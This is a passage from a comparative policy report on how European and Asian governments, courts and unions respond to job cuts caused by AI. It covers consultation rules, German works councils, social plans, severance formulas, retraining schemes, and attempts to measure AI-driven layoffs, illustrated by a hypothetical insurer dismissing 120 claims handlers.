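The hardest question is when an employer starts "contemplating" redundancies. The insurer might buy the software in January, test it until September and only then work out how many people it needs. In a 2009 case about a Fujitsu Siemens factory in Finland, the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate or plan redundancies. Buying software does not necessarily do that, since the insurer could use it to handle more claims with the same staff. But if the business case for the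 purchase depends on saving 120 salaries, waiting until September to start consulting looks too late.

The directive also applies when a parent company makes the decision. If the insurer's parent chose the software and ordered the cuts, the insurer would still have to consult its workers. It could not use the parent's failure to provide the necessary information as an excuse.

### Changes in how people work

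A second directive requires consultation even when nobody faces dismissal. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) applies either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20, as each country chooses. Employers must consult on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes in work organisation" and on how employment is likely to change, especially when jobs are under threat.

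Software that takes over most of an insurer's claims department would be a substantial change by any ordinary reading. The second duty, which covers the probable development of employment, would also apply if the insurer planned to shrink by leaving posts unfilled. Workers' representatives could then ask about the plan, a chance American layoff laws would not give them.

The representatives are entitled to enough information to study the plan, a meeting with the employer and a reasoned reply to their opinion. Here too, they cannot veto the plan. Member states may let an employer withhold information or skip consultation when disclosure would seriously harm the business, but a court or public body must be able to review the employer's decision. Parliament and the Council let member states set the penalties and asked only that they be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

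A national court can enforce such a duty. In February 2025 a French judge in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI applications until it had finished consulting its works council. The company had called the rollout a pilot, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools. The order gave the works council time to give its opinion, though the company did not have to follow it.

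### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, does little for people who lose their jobs to AI. It puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, which at work include software that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, assigns tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates staff.

Employers using these systems have fewer duties than the companies that supply them, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Pape, 2026). Employers' main duties are to tell workers before using the system on them and to make sure a person oversees it.

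If the insurer's system only reads claims and proposes payments, it is not high-risk under the AI Act's employment rules, even if it makes 120 people unnecessary. The duty to inform would apply if the system also scored each handler's speed and accuracy, or if the insurer used another system to choose which 120 people would lose their jobs. The Act has no counterpart to California's SB 951, which deals with software that takes over jobs.

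Even the duty to inform has not taken effect yet. EU lawmakers planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the workplace uses described above, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay matters least in countries whose national laws already give workers' representatives stronger rights.

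### German works councils

Germany is one of those countries. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists more than a dozen rights that an AI project can trigger. The following rights matter most when jobs are at stake.

| Stage | What the works council can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the system | Early information and talks about its effects on staff | Nothing, but a court can enforce the talks |
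| Assessing the system | An outside expert, at the employer's expense | Nothing |
| Before using software that can monitor staff | An agreement on its use | The use of the software |
| Before using AI to select people for dismissal | An agreement on the selection guidelines | The employer's own guidelines |
| Before a major operational change | Talks about the change, and a social plan | Not the change itself, though some courts may delay it |

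The German legislature strengthened several of these rights in 2021 by adding references to AI to three sections of its works council law, according to JD Supra. The sections cover outside experts, early information and selection guidelines.

The right over monitoring probably gives a works council its strongest bargaining position. The right exists to protect privacy, and it applies to any software capable of monitoring people. Claims software usually records who handled which file and when, so the insurer would need the works council's agreement before using it. The works council cannot forbid the 120 dismissals, but it can delay the software that makes them possible, and it may ask for job guarantees or retraining in return for its agreement.

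If the two sides cannot agree on the software, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the works council each appoint the same number of members, and a neutral chair breaks ties. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the council can delay the software but cannot block it indefinitely. The employer pays for the committee.

Covington warns that these proceedings often delay projects substantially. A labour court may also stop an employer from introducing a system, or suspend one already in use, until the employer has respected the council's rights.

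All this applies only where employees have elected a works council, and many companies, especially small ones, have none. Their staff still benefit from the rules on dismissal, but nobody can demand a social plan or an agreement on the software.

### Social plans and transfer companies

A large job cut in Germany involves two negotiations. In the first, the employer and works council discuss whether, when and how the cut should happen. The council cannot force an agreement, but workers may be able to claim compensation if the employer does not seriously try to reach one.

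The second negotiation produces a social plan (Sozialplan), which compensates workers for their losses. If the two sides can't agree, the conciliation committee can impose a plan after considering what the company can afford. If the cut consists only of dismissals, the council can enforce a plan only when enough workers are dismissed, as would be the case at the insurer. Companies in their first four years are generally exempt, which would include many AI start-ups.

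The law sets no standard amount. Negotiators often multiply the years of service by the monthly wage and a factor that they bargain over. For a claims handler with six years' service and a wage of 4,000 euros a month, a factor of 0.5 gives:

6 × 4,000 × 0.5 = 12,000 euros

For 120 such workers, the total is 1.44 million euros. A factor of 1, which would match the Chinese formula for lawful severance, would double that total.

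A social plan can also provide for a transfer company (Transfergesellschaft). Workers agree to leave their employer and join this separate company, where they get training and help finding a job for up to a year. The public employment agency pays them 60 percent of their lost net wage, or 67 percent if they have children. The old employer pays other costs, such as social insurance contributions, and often tops up the income.

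The transfer company is close to what China's State Council might mean by an unemployment buffer period, but with details that the Chinese guidelines lack. It lasts at most a year, the worker has a contract, and the law sets who pays for what. However, the worker normally gives up the right to challenge the dismissal in court and may still be unemployed when the year ends.

### What happens when an employer skips a step

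The EU's redundancy directive sets no penalty for employers that ignore it. In October 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C-134/24, Tomann* (2025) that when a German employer had dismissed people without first notifying the employment agency, the dismissals could not take effect until 30 days after a proper notification, the National Law Review reported.

On 1 April 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled in *6 AZR 157/22* (2026) that a dismissal is void if the employer never notified the agency. The same day, in *6 AZR 152/22* (2026), it reached the same result for an employer that had notified the agency before finishing its talks with the works council. The rulings disappointed some employers who had hoped for more lenient treatment, perhaps a chance to file the notification late and keep the dismissals. Neither case concerned AI, but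 the rulings apply whatever the reason for the job cuts.

Minor errors in a notification do not automatically invalidate the dismissals, according to *Federal Labor Court* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the court's decisions. Another law firm, GvW (2026), advises companies not to treat this as a general all-clear.

Voiding a dismissal is a much stronger sanction than the back pay due under the WARN Act. In Germany, a worker whose dismissal is void is still employed, and the employer may owe wages for the entire dispute, less any earnings from other work. In the first of the two April cases, the final ruling came almost five years after the Hamburg labour court's judgment. To benefit, workers normally have to sue within three weeks of receiving the dismissal notice.

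### Help from the EU budget

The EU can also help pay for retraining through the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers. It set up the fund in 2006 for people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. Since 2021 the fund has covered major restructuring for almost any reason, including automation, so a government applying for money does not have to prove that AI caused the job losses.

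The fund can usually help when one company cuts at least 200 jobs in one country within four months, and jobs lost at its suppliers can count toward that total. It pays 60 to 85 percent of the cost of services such as training, career advice and help with starting a business, and the national government pays the rest. The fund does not replace unemployment benefits or anything the employer owes.

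The insurer's 120 workers would normally be too few to reach the threshold. A multinational that spreads its cuts across Europe, such as Allianz Partners, could also cut far more than 200 jobs without reaching the threshold in any one country.

The fund could spend up to 186 million euros a year until the EU revised its budget in 2024 and lowered the limit to 30 million, both in 2018 prices. At 5,000 euros per person, 30 million euros would help 6,000 people a year across the EU. If AI eliminated jobs on the scale that worries China's planners, national governments and employers would have to provide almost all of the help.

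### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could change some of these rules. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas:

- algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job, and AI at work
- health and safety
- workers' rights in subcontracting chains
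- fair digital and green transitions
- enforcement and the role of employers' groups and unions

The fourth area is the most relevant to people who lose their jobs to AI. Pape writes that the Commission could build on the existing directives to involve workers earlier in company decisions. The Commission itself speaks of supporting skills and dialogue so that workers "are not left behind". It has not proposed assessing AI projects for their effect on jobs or slowing any of them down.

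The consultation with unions and employers ended on 28 September. The Commission had still not published its proposal on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters in Brussels, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped to see it adopted in early December. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), it was still unclear in August whether there would be one directive or several. Once the Commission publishes its proposal, Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text. Countries usually get about two years to apply a new directive, so workers are unlikely to gain any rights from the proposal before the end of the decade.

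Parliament cannot propose most EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In December 2025 it requested a directive on algorithmic management, with rules on transparency, human oversight and worker consultation. A month later it requested another on "just transition", which would give every worker a right to training during working hours. That right could help a claims handler prepare for other work before losing the job, while the rules on algorithmic management would mainly help workers who keep their jobs.

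Many European unions have other priorities. The workers who rallied in Brussels came from industries such as construction, transport and hospitality, and their demands concerned subcontracting and labour agencies.

### Too slow or too late

Employers object to the cost of more rules. BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' federation, told the Commission that "quality jobs are a result of competitiveness". According to Pape, the federation considers European jobs generally good already. It is more worried that the workforce is ageing and shrinking and that companies cannot find people with the right skills. If labour is scarce, a rule that keeps claims handlers in jobs that software can do also stops employers who need them from hiring them.

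Delay can cost an employer more than severance. The insurer's 120 claims handlers together earn 480,000 euros a month. If negotiations delayed the dismissals by six months, the insurer would pay 2.88 million euros in wages, twice the cost of the social plan in the example. The handlers would still do some work in that time, but much less than usual if the software were already running. A works council that knows these figures can ask for a more generous plan in return for a quick agreement.

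According to Covington, Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting works councils' rights, and expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals.

Unions complain that workers hear about decisions too late. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they learn about a system shortly before the company installs it, and want collective bargaining to cover its design and introduction. They are writing about software that manages workers, but late notice is at least as serious a problem when software replaces workers, because by the time a company consults on redundancies, it may have signed a contract for several years and promised investors the savings.

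industriAll Europe (2026), a federation of industrial unions, says Europe is too focused on reacting to crises and suffers from a "chronic lack of anticipation". Its general secretary, Kirton-Darling (2026), in *Europe’s Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act*, writes that restructuring still happens to workers and not with them. She wants industrial investment tied to enforceable standards on bargaining, training and job quality. The European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2026), called for binding EU legislation on AI at work in January. In July it found the Commission's ideas not ambitious enough, in a statement that industriAll Europe published, and warned that measures short of legislation would change little.

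Consultation that starts after a company has bought AI software is unlikely to change the decision, but it still takes months. Starting earlier would help workers and might spare the employer some delay, since the talks could run while it tests the software. But employers often don't know at that stage how many jobs the software will replace, and they may not want to alarm their staff over a project that could fail.

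Earlier consultation would not help everyone. Because job applicants have no vote, workers' representatives answer only to the employees who elected them. A works council facing 120 dismissals therefore has good reason to accept a hiring freeze instead, even though the freeze leaves applicants with fewer openings.

### The insurer in Germany

If the insurer were German and had a works council, it could not complete the job cuts within a month. It would have to tell the council about the software while still planning it, then reach agreement with the council on how to use the data the software records about staff, and negotiate the job cuts and the social plan. It could notify the employment agency and send out dismissals only after completing the redundancy talks. A claims handler with six years' service would then have at least two months' notice. Even a quick process would take about six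 months from the first serious talks to the last working day.

German courts ask whether the work has really disappeared and whether the employer could offer the person another vacant job. But they generally accept the business decision behind a job cut unless it is plainly arbitrary, so the insurer would not have to prove that it needed the software. The Beijing arbitrators, by contrast, ruled against the map-maker's employer partly because the company had chosen to adopt AI.

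A German employer also cannot simply keep its best performers. When choosing among people who do comparable work, it has to consider their age, length of service, dependants and any severe disability. It can make exceptions for staff with essential skills, but the younger claims handlers would be the most likely to lose their jobs.

The insurer might therefore prefer not to replace people who leave. It would still have to discuss this with the works council as part of its workforce planning, and reach an agreement with the council on the software if the software could monitor staff. But without dismissals, the insurer would probably have no social plan to pay for, and the council would have little reason to object.

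## How Singapore, South Korea, Britain, Japan and India respond

These five countries rely on different tools, most of them older than today's AI.

| Country | Main tool | Who decides on a large job cut |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | State-funded retraining | The employer, following joint advice from government, employers and unions |
| South Korea | Collective bargaining | The employer, under the threat of a strike and review by a court |
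| Britain | Consultation before large job cuts | The employer, after hearing workers' representatives |
| Japan | Court limits on dismissal | The employer, but a court can void the dismissals |
| India | Official permission in large factories | The government in large factories, the employer in offices |

### Singapore

Singapore comes closest to China's approach, because the state leads and relies mainly on funding and advice. The Ministry of Manpower makes employment policy with the National Trades Union Congress and the Singapore National Employers Federation. Shortly before May Day 2026, the three announced a joint council on AI, which the union congress had proposed. According to the ministry's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council*, the council will coordinate training, support for workers in threatened occupations and help for companies that reorganise work around AI.

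Jeffrey Siow, a minister who helped lead the Singapore government's Economic Strategy Review, said "the principle is to protect the worker, but not the job" (The Online Citizen, *Singapore unveils 32 Economic Strategy Review recommendations for growth and jobs*, 2026). The review recommends "career bridges", planned routes from an at-risk occupation to a safer one that uses similar skills. It also says Singapore cannot hold back on technology, so it has no equivalent of China's call for caution in labour-intensive industries.

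In *Speech By Minister for Manpower Dr Tan See Leng*, Tan (2026) told parliament in March that AI adoption should enhance workers' potential and not replace it. In practice, the government steers AI adoption with subsidies. A company that redesigns jobs can claim 70 percent of the cost, up to S$150,000 (about $115,000), five times the limit of an earlier scheme. If the insurer with 400 employees spent the full grant on new roles for its 120 claims handlers, the grant would provide S$1,250 for each of them. That amount would probably not change the decision of an insurer that already planned to cut the jobs.

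Singapore gives citizens aged 40 and over a S$4,000 credit that they can use for any of more than 7,000 courses. If they leave work for a long full-time course, the state also pays them half their average income, from S$300 to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months over a lifetime, according to the Ministry of Education's *Enhancing Support for Mid-career Individuals under the SkillsFuture Level-up Programme* (2025). Those who study part-time can get S$300 a month. China also promises state-led training, but its guidelines give no amounts.

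Support for people who are only looking for work is smaller. Workforce Singapore (2025), then the state's job-matching agency, described a new scheme that pays up to S$6,000 over six months. To qualify, people must have lost their job involuntarily and earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average, and the value of their home must be below a limit (AskGov, *Who can qualify for the Jobseeker Support scheme?*).

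A claims handler who earned S$4,000 a month would therefore get at most a quarter of that wage for six months while job-hunting. A handler over 40 who trained full-time could get a training allowance of S$2,000 a month, or S$48,000 over two years, but a 35-year-old would get no training allowance. Jasmin Lau, who took over the manpower ministry in July, is considering whether to remove age limits and support more middle-income workers, according to *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026).

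Some newer measures are for younger people. Since 16 September, Singaporeans who take selected AI courses have received six months of free access to premium AI tools, according to gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026). Tan said the offer would be open to people aged 25 and over. The government also pays 70 percent of the cost of some graduate traineeships. More than 400 people had started one by March, and Lau plans to make the traineeships longer. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has warned against automating the routine work that beginners learn from, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026). But Tan opposed a general wage subsidy for small companies that hire graduates, partly because employers might use it to replace older staff with cheaper young ones.

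Singapore's law on layoff notice is weak. Employers with at least 10 staff must report a retrenchment, the local term for a redundancy, within five working days after telling the worker, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Mandatory Retrenchment Notifications*. Earlier notice is voluntary, much like the advance warning that China's State Council encourages. Employers also have no statutory duty to consult workers first or to pay a minimum severance (Jumabhoy, 2026, *Ministry Of Manpower To Review Proposals To Make Advance Retrenchment Notifications Mandatory*).

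Reform has been slow. In March the ministry agreed to consider compulsory advance notification. The employers' federation had warned of serious practical difficulties, and by May the government was discussing how to encourage earlier notice. In September Lau urged companies to tell workers more about their AI plans and not to mistake "a quiet workforce for an agreeable workforce", according to CNA's *Companies should be more transparent with workers about AI plans* (2026).

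Most employers follow the advice on severance even though it is not law. The norm is two weeks' to one month's salary per year of service, according to Tripartite Alliance Limited's *Responsible Retrenchment Practices*. Lau told parliament in October that 88 percent of employers had paid, as reported in AsiaOne's *MOM reviewing worker support measures as retrenchments hit highest level since 2020* (2026). Her ministry is considering whether to restrict access to foreign workers or grants for companies that can afford to pay but refuse. This would back administrative direction with a clear penalty, which China's guidelines lack.

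The Economic Strategy Review cites DBS, Singapore's largest bank, as a model for retraining staff for new roles such as managing AI agents. But in February 2025 DBS said that AI would let it reduce its contract and temporary workforce by about 4,000 over three years as assignments ended. In Singapore the end of a fixed-term contract does not count as a retrenchment, so the notification rule and the advice on severance do not cover these workers.

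The insurer could probably dismiss its 120 permanent claims handlers within the month it wants. It would give them the notice set in their contracts, or pay them in place of notice, and report the cuts within five working days. If they each earned S$4,000 a month and had six years' service, the usual severance would total about S$1.3 million to S$2.9 million. The ministry could press the insurer to pay but could not order it to, unless the workers' contracts or a union agreement promised the money.

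### South Korea

South Korean workers have more power to resist automation where they have a strong union. The best-known dispute is at Hyundai Motor, which controls Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92 percent of Hyundai workers who voted in June 2026 backed a possible strike, and that they demanded a veto over robots in the factories. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, thought the union had already accepted that the robots would come and wanted a deal to limit the harm to workers.

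Hyundai denied that the robots had anything to do with the dispute. It said that the union's demands concerned pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go only to its American plant, in 2028, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, a report for a Russian technology site. The two accounts are compatible, since a union can use a pay strike to win promises about jobs, which Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, described as the union's plan.

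The strikes totalled 60 hours and included the first full-day walkout in ten years. On 25 August the two sides reached a tentative deal, and the union scheduled a vote on it for 31 August. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), workers would get large bonuses and 100,000 won (about $70) more a month in basic pay. The company and union would share information on new projects, but the newspaper's summary mentions no veto over robots.

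The agreement also allows for a retirement age of 65 if the law changes. Hyundai could bring in robots as older workers retire, without dismissing anyone, but later retirement would slow that process.

The Korea Times put sales lost to the strikes at more than 2.3 trillion won, whereas *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gave the company's estimate as more than 1 trillion won. Even the lower figure, about $700 million, helps explain why a large manufacturer takes its union's views on robots seriously.

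A change to South Korea's union law, known as the "yellow envelope" law, has strengthened the unions' position. The name comes from the envelopes in which people sent donations to strikers whom a company had sued. Since 10 March 2026, the law has allowed workers to strike over management decisions that affect their working conditions. The Supreme Court had previously treated restructuring as a matter for management, over which unions generally could not strike. The law also limits the damages that companies can claim from strikers.

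The labour ministry's guidance on the new right separates a business decision, such as an investment, from its effects on workers. A union cannot demand talks merely because a company buys robots, but it can when dismissals or transfers are a foreseeable result. Companies and unions will probably disagree about when a job loss becomes foreseeable. Hyundai, for example, can argue that robots in the American state of Georgia do not yet affect anyone in South Korea.

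Under the law, a company that effectively controls the working conditions of a contractor's staff can now also count as their employer in bargaining. Most dismissal laws don't cover these workers. If the insurer used an outside call centre and decided what its staff did and when, their union could ask to negotiate with the insurer about an AI system that would answer the calls.

The South Korean government's plan relies on training and faster adoption of AI. The labour ministry aims to give AI training to about a million people over five years, while the industry ministry brings manufacturers and technology companies together to put AI and robots into factories. The country's main AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra requirements for systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, but it does not restrict replacing workers. Like China's leaders, the government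 is promoting AI while trying to limit the harm, but unlike them it faces independent unions that can stop production.

To dismiss 120 people, the insurer would have to show an "urgent managerial necessity", try to avoid the dismissals and choose fairly whom to dismiss. It would have to notify the union or another workers' representative 50 days in advance and consult them in good faith. It would also have to report the plan to the labour ministry, because it would be dismissing more than 10 percent of its staff. The insurer need not be near bankruptcy, because courts accept cuts that prepare for a future crisis. But wanting higher profits might not be enough on its own.

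If the insurer hired people for the same work within three years, it would first have to offer the jobs to those it had dismissed. In China, the period is six months. South Korean financial companies often avoid these requirements by paying staff to leave voluntarily, and the insurer would probably do the same.

### Britain

Britain kept its rules on collective redundancies when it left the EU. They apply when an employer plans to make at least 20 people redundant at one site within 90 days. The employer must consult a recognised union or, if there is none, elected staff representatives. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days before if the employer plans at least 100 redundancies. As in the EU, the employer makes the final decision.

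The employer must also notify the government by the same deadline, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. Employers have long been able to tick new technology as a reason on the official form, but the form does not require the details about AI that California now does.

An employer that skips the consultation may have to pay a protective award, which is compensation set by an employment tribunal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay per worker from April 2026. If the 120 claims handlers each earned £600 a week, the calculation would be:

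180 ÷ 7 × £600 = £15,429 per worker, or about £1.85 million in total

This is more than four times the statutory redundancy pay. A handler in their thirties with six years' service is entitled to a week's pay for each year, or £3,600, so 120 of them would get £432,000. Tribunals usually start from the maximum award when an employer has not consulted at all, and reduce it if there are good reasons to.

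The case for a higher penalty became stronger in March 2022, when P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without consulting their unions. Its chief executive told members of parliament that the company knew it had a duty to consult but chose not to because no union would have accepted the plan. P&O offered the workers money to settle their claims. A company can still do this under the new law, but it would cost more. For the insurer, the maximum award equals about six months of the wages it would save, so breaking the law could still be profitable if acting quickly were valuable enough. British tribunals do not void dismissals for lack of consultation, whereas German courts can void them for some failures.

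British law also restricts employers' reasons for dismissal much less than Chinese courts do. A redundancy exists when a business needs fewer people to do a particular kind of work, whatever the cause. Job cuts caused by claims software clearly meet this definition, and tribunals rarely ask whether the employer should have bought the software. They do check whether the employer warned and consulted each person, selected fairly and looked for other jobs in the company. Workers currently need two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but from January 2027 they will need only six months.

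The British government has so far responded to AI with training and research. In January 2026 it set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the effects on the labour market and advise ministers. On the same day it raised its target for AI training to 10 million workers by 2030. Some of the free courses take less than 20 minutes, which is enough to introduce workers to AI tools but not to train them for a new occupation. People who lose their jobs get less income support than in many other European countries. Contribution-based unemployment benefit pays less than £100 a week for up to six months.

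The British insurer could not complete its plan in a month and would probably need two to three, about half as long as in Germany. It would have to notify the government, arrange an election of representatives if it had no union, and start consultation at least 45 days before the first dismissal. It could give notice only once the consultation was genuinely over, and handlers with six years' service are entitled to at least six weeks' notice.

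### Japan

Japan relies mainly on its courts. Under the Labour Contracts Act, a dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds or is not socially acceptable. When an employer dismisses people for business reasons, judges consider whether it needed to cut staff, tried to avoid dismissals, chose people reasonably, and explained and discussed the plan. A profitable insurer that only wanted to save wages would have a weak case. The reasoning resembles that of China's Hangzhou ruling, but a Japanese worker who wins remains an employee and can claim back pay.

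A shortage of workers makes automation less threatening in Japan. In 2023 the Recruit Works Institute, a research body, projected that the country would be short of 11 million workers by 2040. But the economy ministry expects a surplus of more than two million office workers by then, alongside shortages of people who can use AI and robots, so a claims handler could still be in an occupation with too few jobs.

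In 2022 Japan's government promised 1 trillion yen (about $7 billion) for retraining over five years. Since October 2025, people who have paid into employment insurance for at least five years can take unpaid leave to study and receive the equivalent of unemployment benefit for 90 to 150 days, so they can retrain before they lose their job.

The insurer would probably move most of the 120 to other work and offer the rest money to retire early. Fukoku Mutual Life, a Japanese insurer, faced a similar choice in 2017, when it began using IBM's Watson software to help assess medical claims. It planned to cut 34 jobs, almost 30 percent of the department, partly by letting temporary contracts run out. More than a third of Japanese employees have part-time, temporary or other non-regular jobs, and they bear much of the risk of job loss that the courts protect permanent staff from.

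### India

Most Indian workers have informal jobs, without the contracts or social insurance that dismissal laws depend on. The government's best-known ideas on AI are therefore about access to the technology. In 2025 NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, proposed AI tools for the country's 490 million informal workers, such as voice services in their own languages.

The more immediate danger is to outsourced services, which employ millions of Indians to write software, answer calls and process documents for foreign companies. NITI Aayog warned that employment in technology services could fall from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It also said India could create up to 4 million new jobs if it trained enough people. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest company in the industry, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, though its chief executive blamed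 a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason.

Consultation laws in other countries do little for these workers. If a British insurer ended its contract with a claims office in Pune because new software did the work, the Indian staff would not count towards the 20 redundancies that trigger consultation in Britain. The insurer would make the decision abroad, and the workers' own employer could truthfully attribute any layoffs to the loss of a client.

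India gives officials more power over job cuts than China's guidelines do, but only in some workplaces. Under a labour code in force since November 2025, factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need government permission to retrench anyone. Officials can refuse, but permission counts as given if they do not reply within 60 days. The government raised the threshold from 100 workers in the hope that companies would be more willing to grow.

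An insurer's office does not need this permission, even with 400 employees. The insurer would have to notify the government, give the claims handlers a month's notice or a month's wages instead, and pay them 15 days' wages for each year of service. It would normally have to dismiss the most recently hired people first. It would also have to pay another 15 days' wages per dismissed worker into a reskilling fund, which passes the money on to the worker. The fund is a small version of what Ma Yide proposed for China. Indian workers receive the money whether or not AI caused the dismissal, and do not have to spend it on training.

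## Whether governments can tell which jobs AI removes

India's reskilling payment does not depend on whether AI caused a dismissal, but China's guidelines and several American state laws rely on identifying the job losses that AI causes. A Chinese official assessing an AI project needs a forecast of the jobs it will remove, while an American employer filling in a disclosure form must judge whether AI caused job losses after the fact. Employers have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide AI's role, and economists with records on millions of workers still disagree about how much AI has reduced employment.

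### Counts based on what employers announce

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. Giella reported that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total, from January to November 2026. These figures record the reasons employers gave and do not independently measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

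Goldman Sachs similarly counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI, and its economists found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when someone leaves. Challenger's total since 2023 was about 193,000 at the end of October. The two totals are close, but both rely on company announcements, so they probably share the same errors.

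The monthly figures jump around too much to be a good measure of what AI can do.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Job cuts attributed to AI fell by a factor of thirty between May and October, then largely recovered in November. AI's usefulness to employers cannot have changed that much so quickly. The figures depend on when a few large companies announce their plans. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so some of the jobs counted in November may last for years. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that one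 of them, Allstate, plans to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency programme.

Even if AI caused every cut that American employers blamed on it, those cuts would be less than 1 percent of all layoffs. Employers announced 142,393 such cuts in 11 months, but they lay off nearly 2 million people in a typical month. Announcements miss many job losses, however. The 208,000 layoffs Goldman counted average about 5,000 a month, whereas its economists estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs gained.

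### Why employers misreport the cause

A company that cuts jobs because sales are weak can tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Among the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, more than half of those that had reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their calls with investors. This does not prove that they exaggerated AI's role.

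Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm behind the count, said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs. A software company, for example, might dismiss 500 salespeople to pay for computing power even though no AI system can do their work. It could truthfully name AI as the reason, but a government that planned retraining as if AI had taken over the sales work would misjudge which jobs remain.

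Employers outside China keep quiet about AI to protect their reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes. Chinese employers have a legal reason as well. After the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings, a company that says it replaced an employee with AI may be admitting to an unlawful dismissal. The employee has a reason to say that AI took the job, because the guidelines promise help to workers replaced by AI.

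In roughly the first year after New York added a question about AI to layoff notices, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none ticked the box for "technological innovation or automation". National Law Review suggests that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies are not reporting it.

The second explanation is more likely. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide attributed just under 5 percent of their announced cuts to AI. At that rate, seven or eight of the 160 companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because a few very large companies may account for most of the national figure. But companies have less reason to mention AI on a form for a regulator than in an announcement to investors. Connecticut's disclosure rule has applied only since October and California's has not started, so it is too early to tell whether a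 stricter duty works better.

### What payroll records show

Economists can compare occupations instead of asking employers for their reasons. If AI is removing jobs, employment should fall behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The most influential study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the American payroll study of young workers that first appeared in August 2025. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. It follows the same set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

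The study found no general collapse in employment. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent across all occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the other occupations. That gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025.

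Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Central banks raised interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone cannot separate the two causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations that differed in exposure to AI but were similar in other ways. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

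| Difference allowed for | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test, though its measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. The gap also remains when the economists exclude technology companies or computer occupations.

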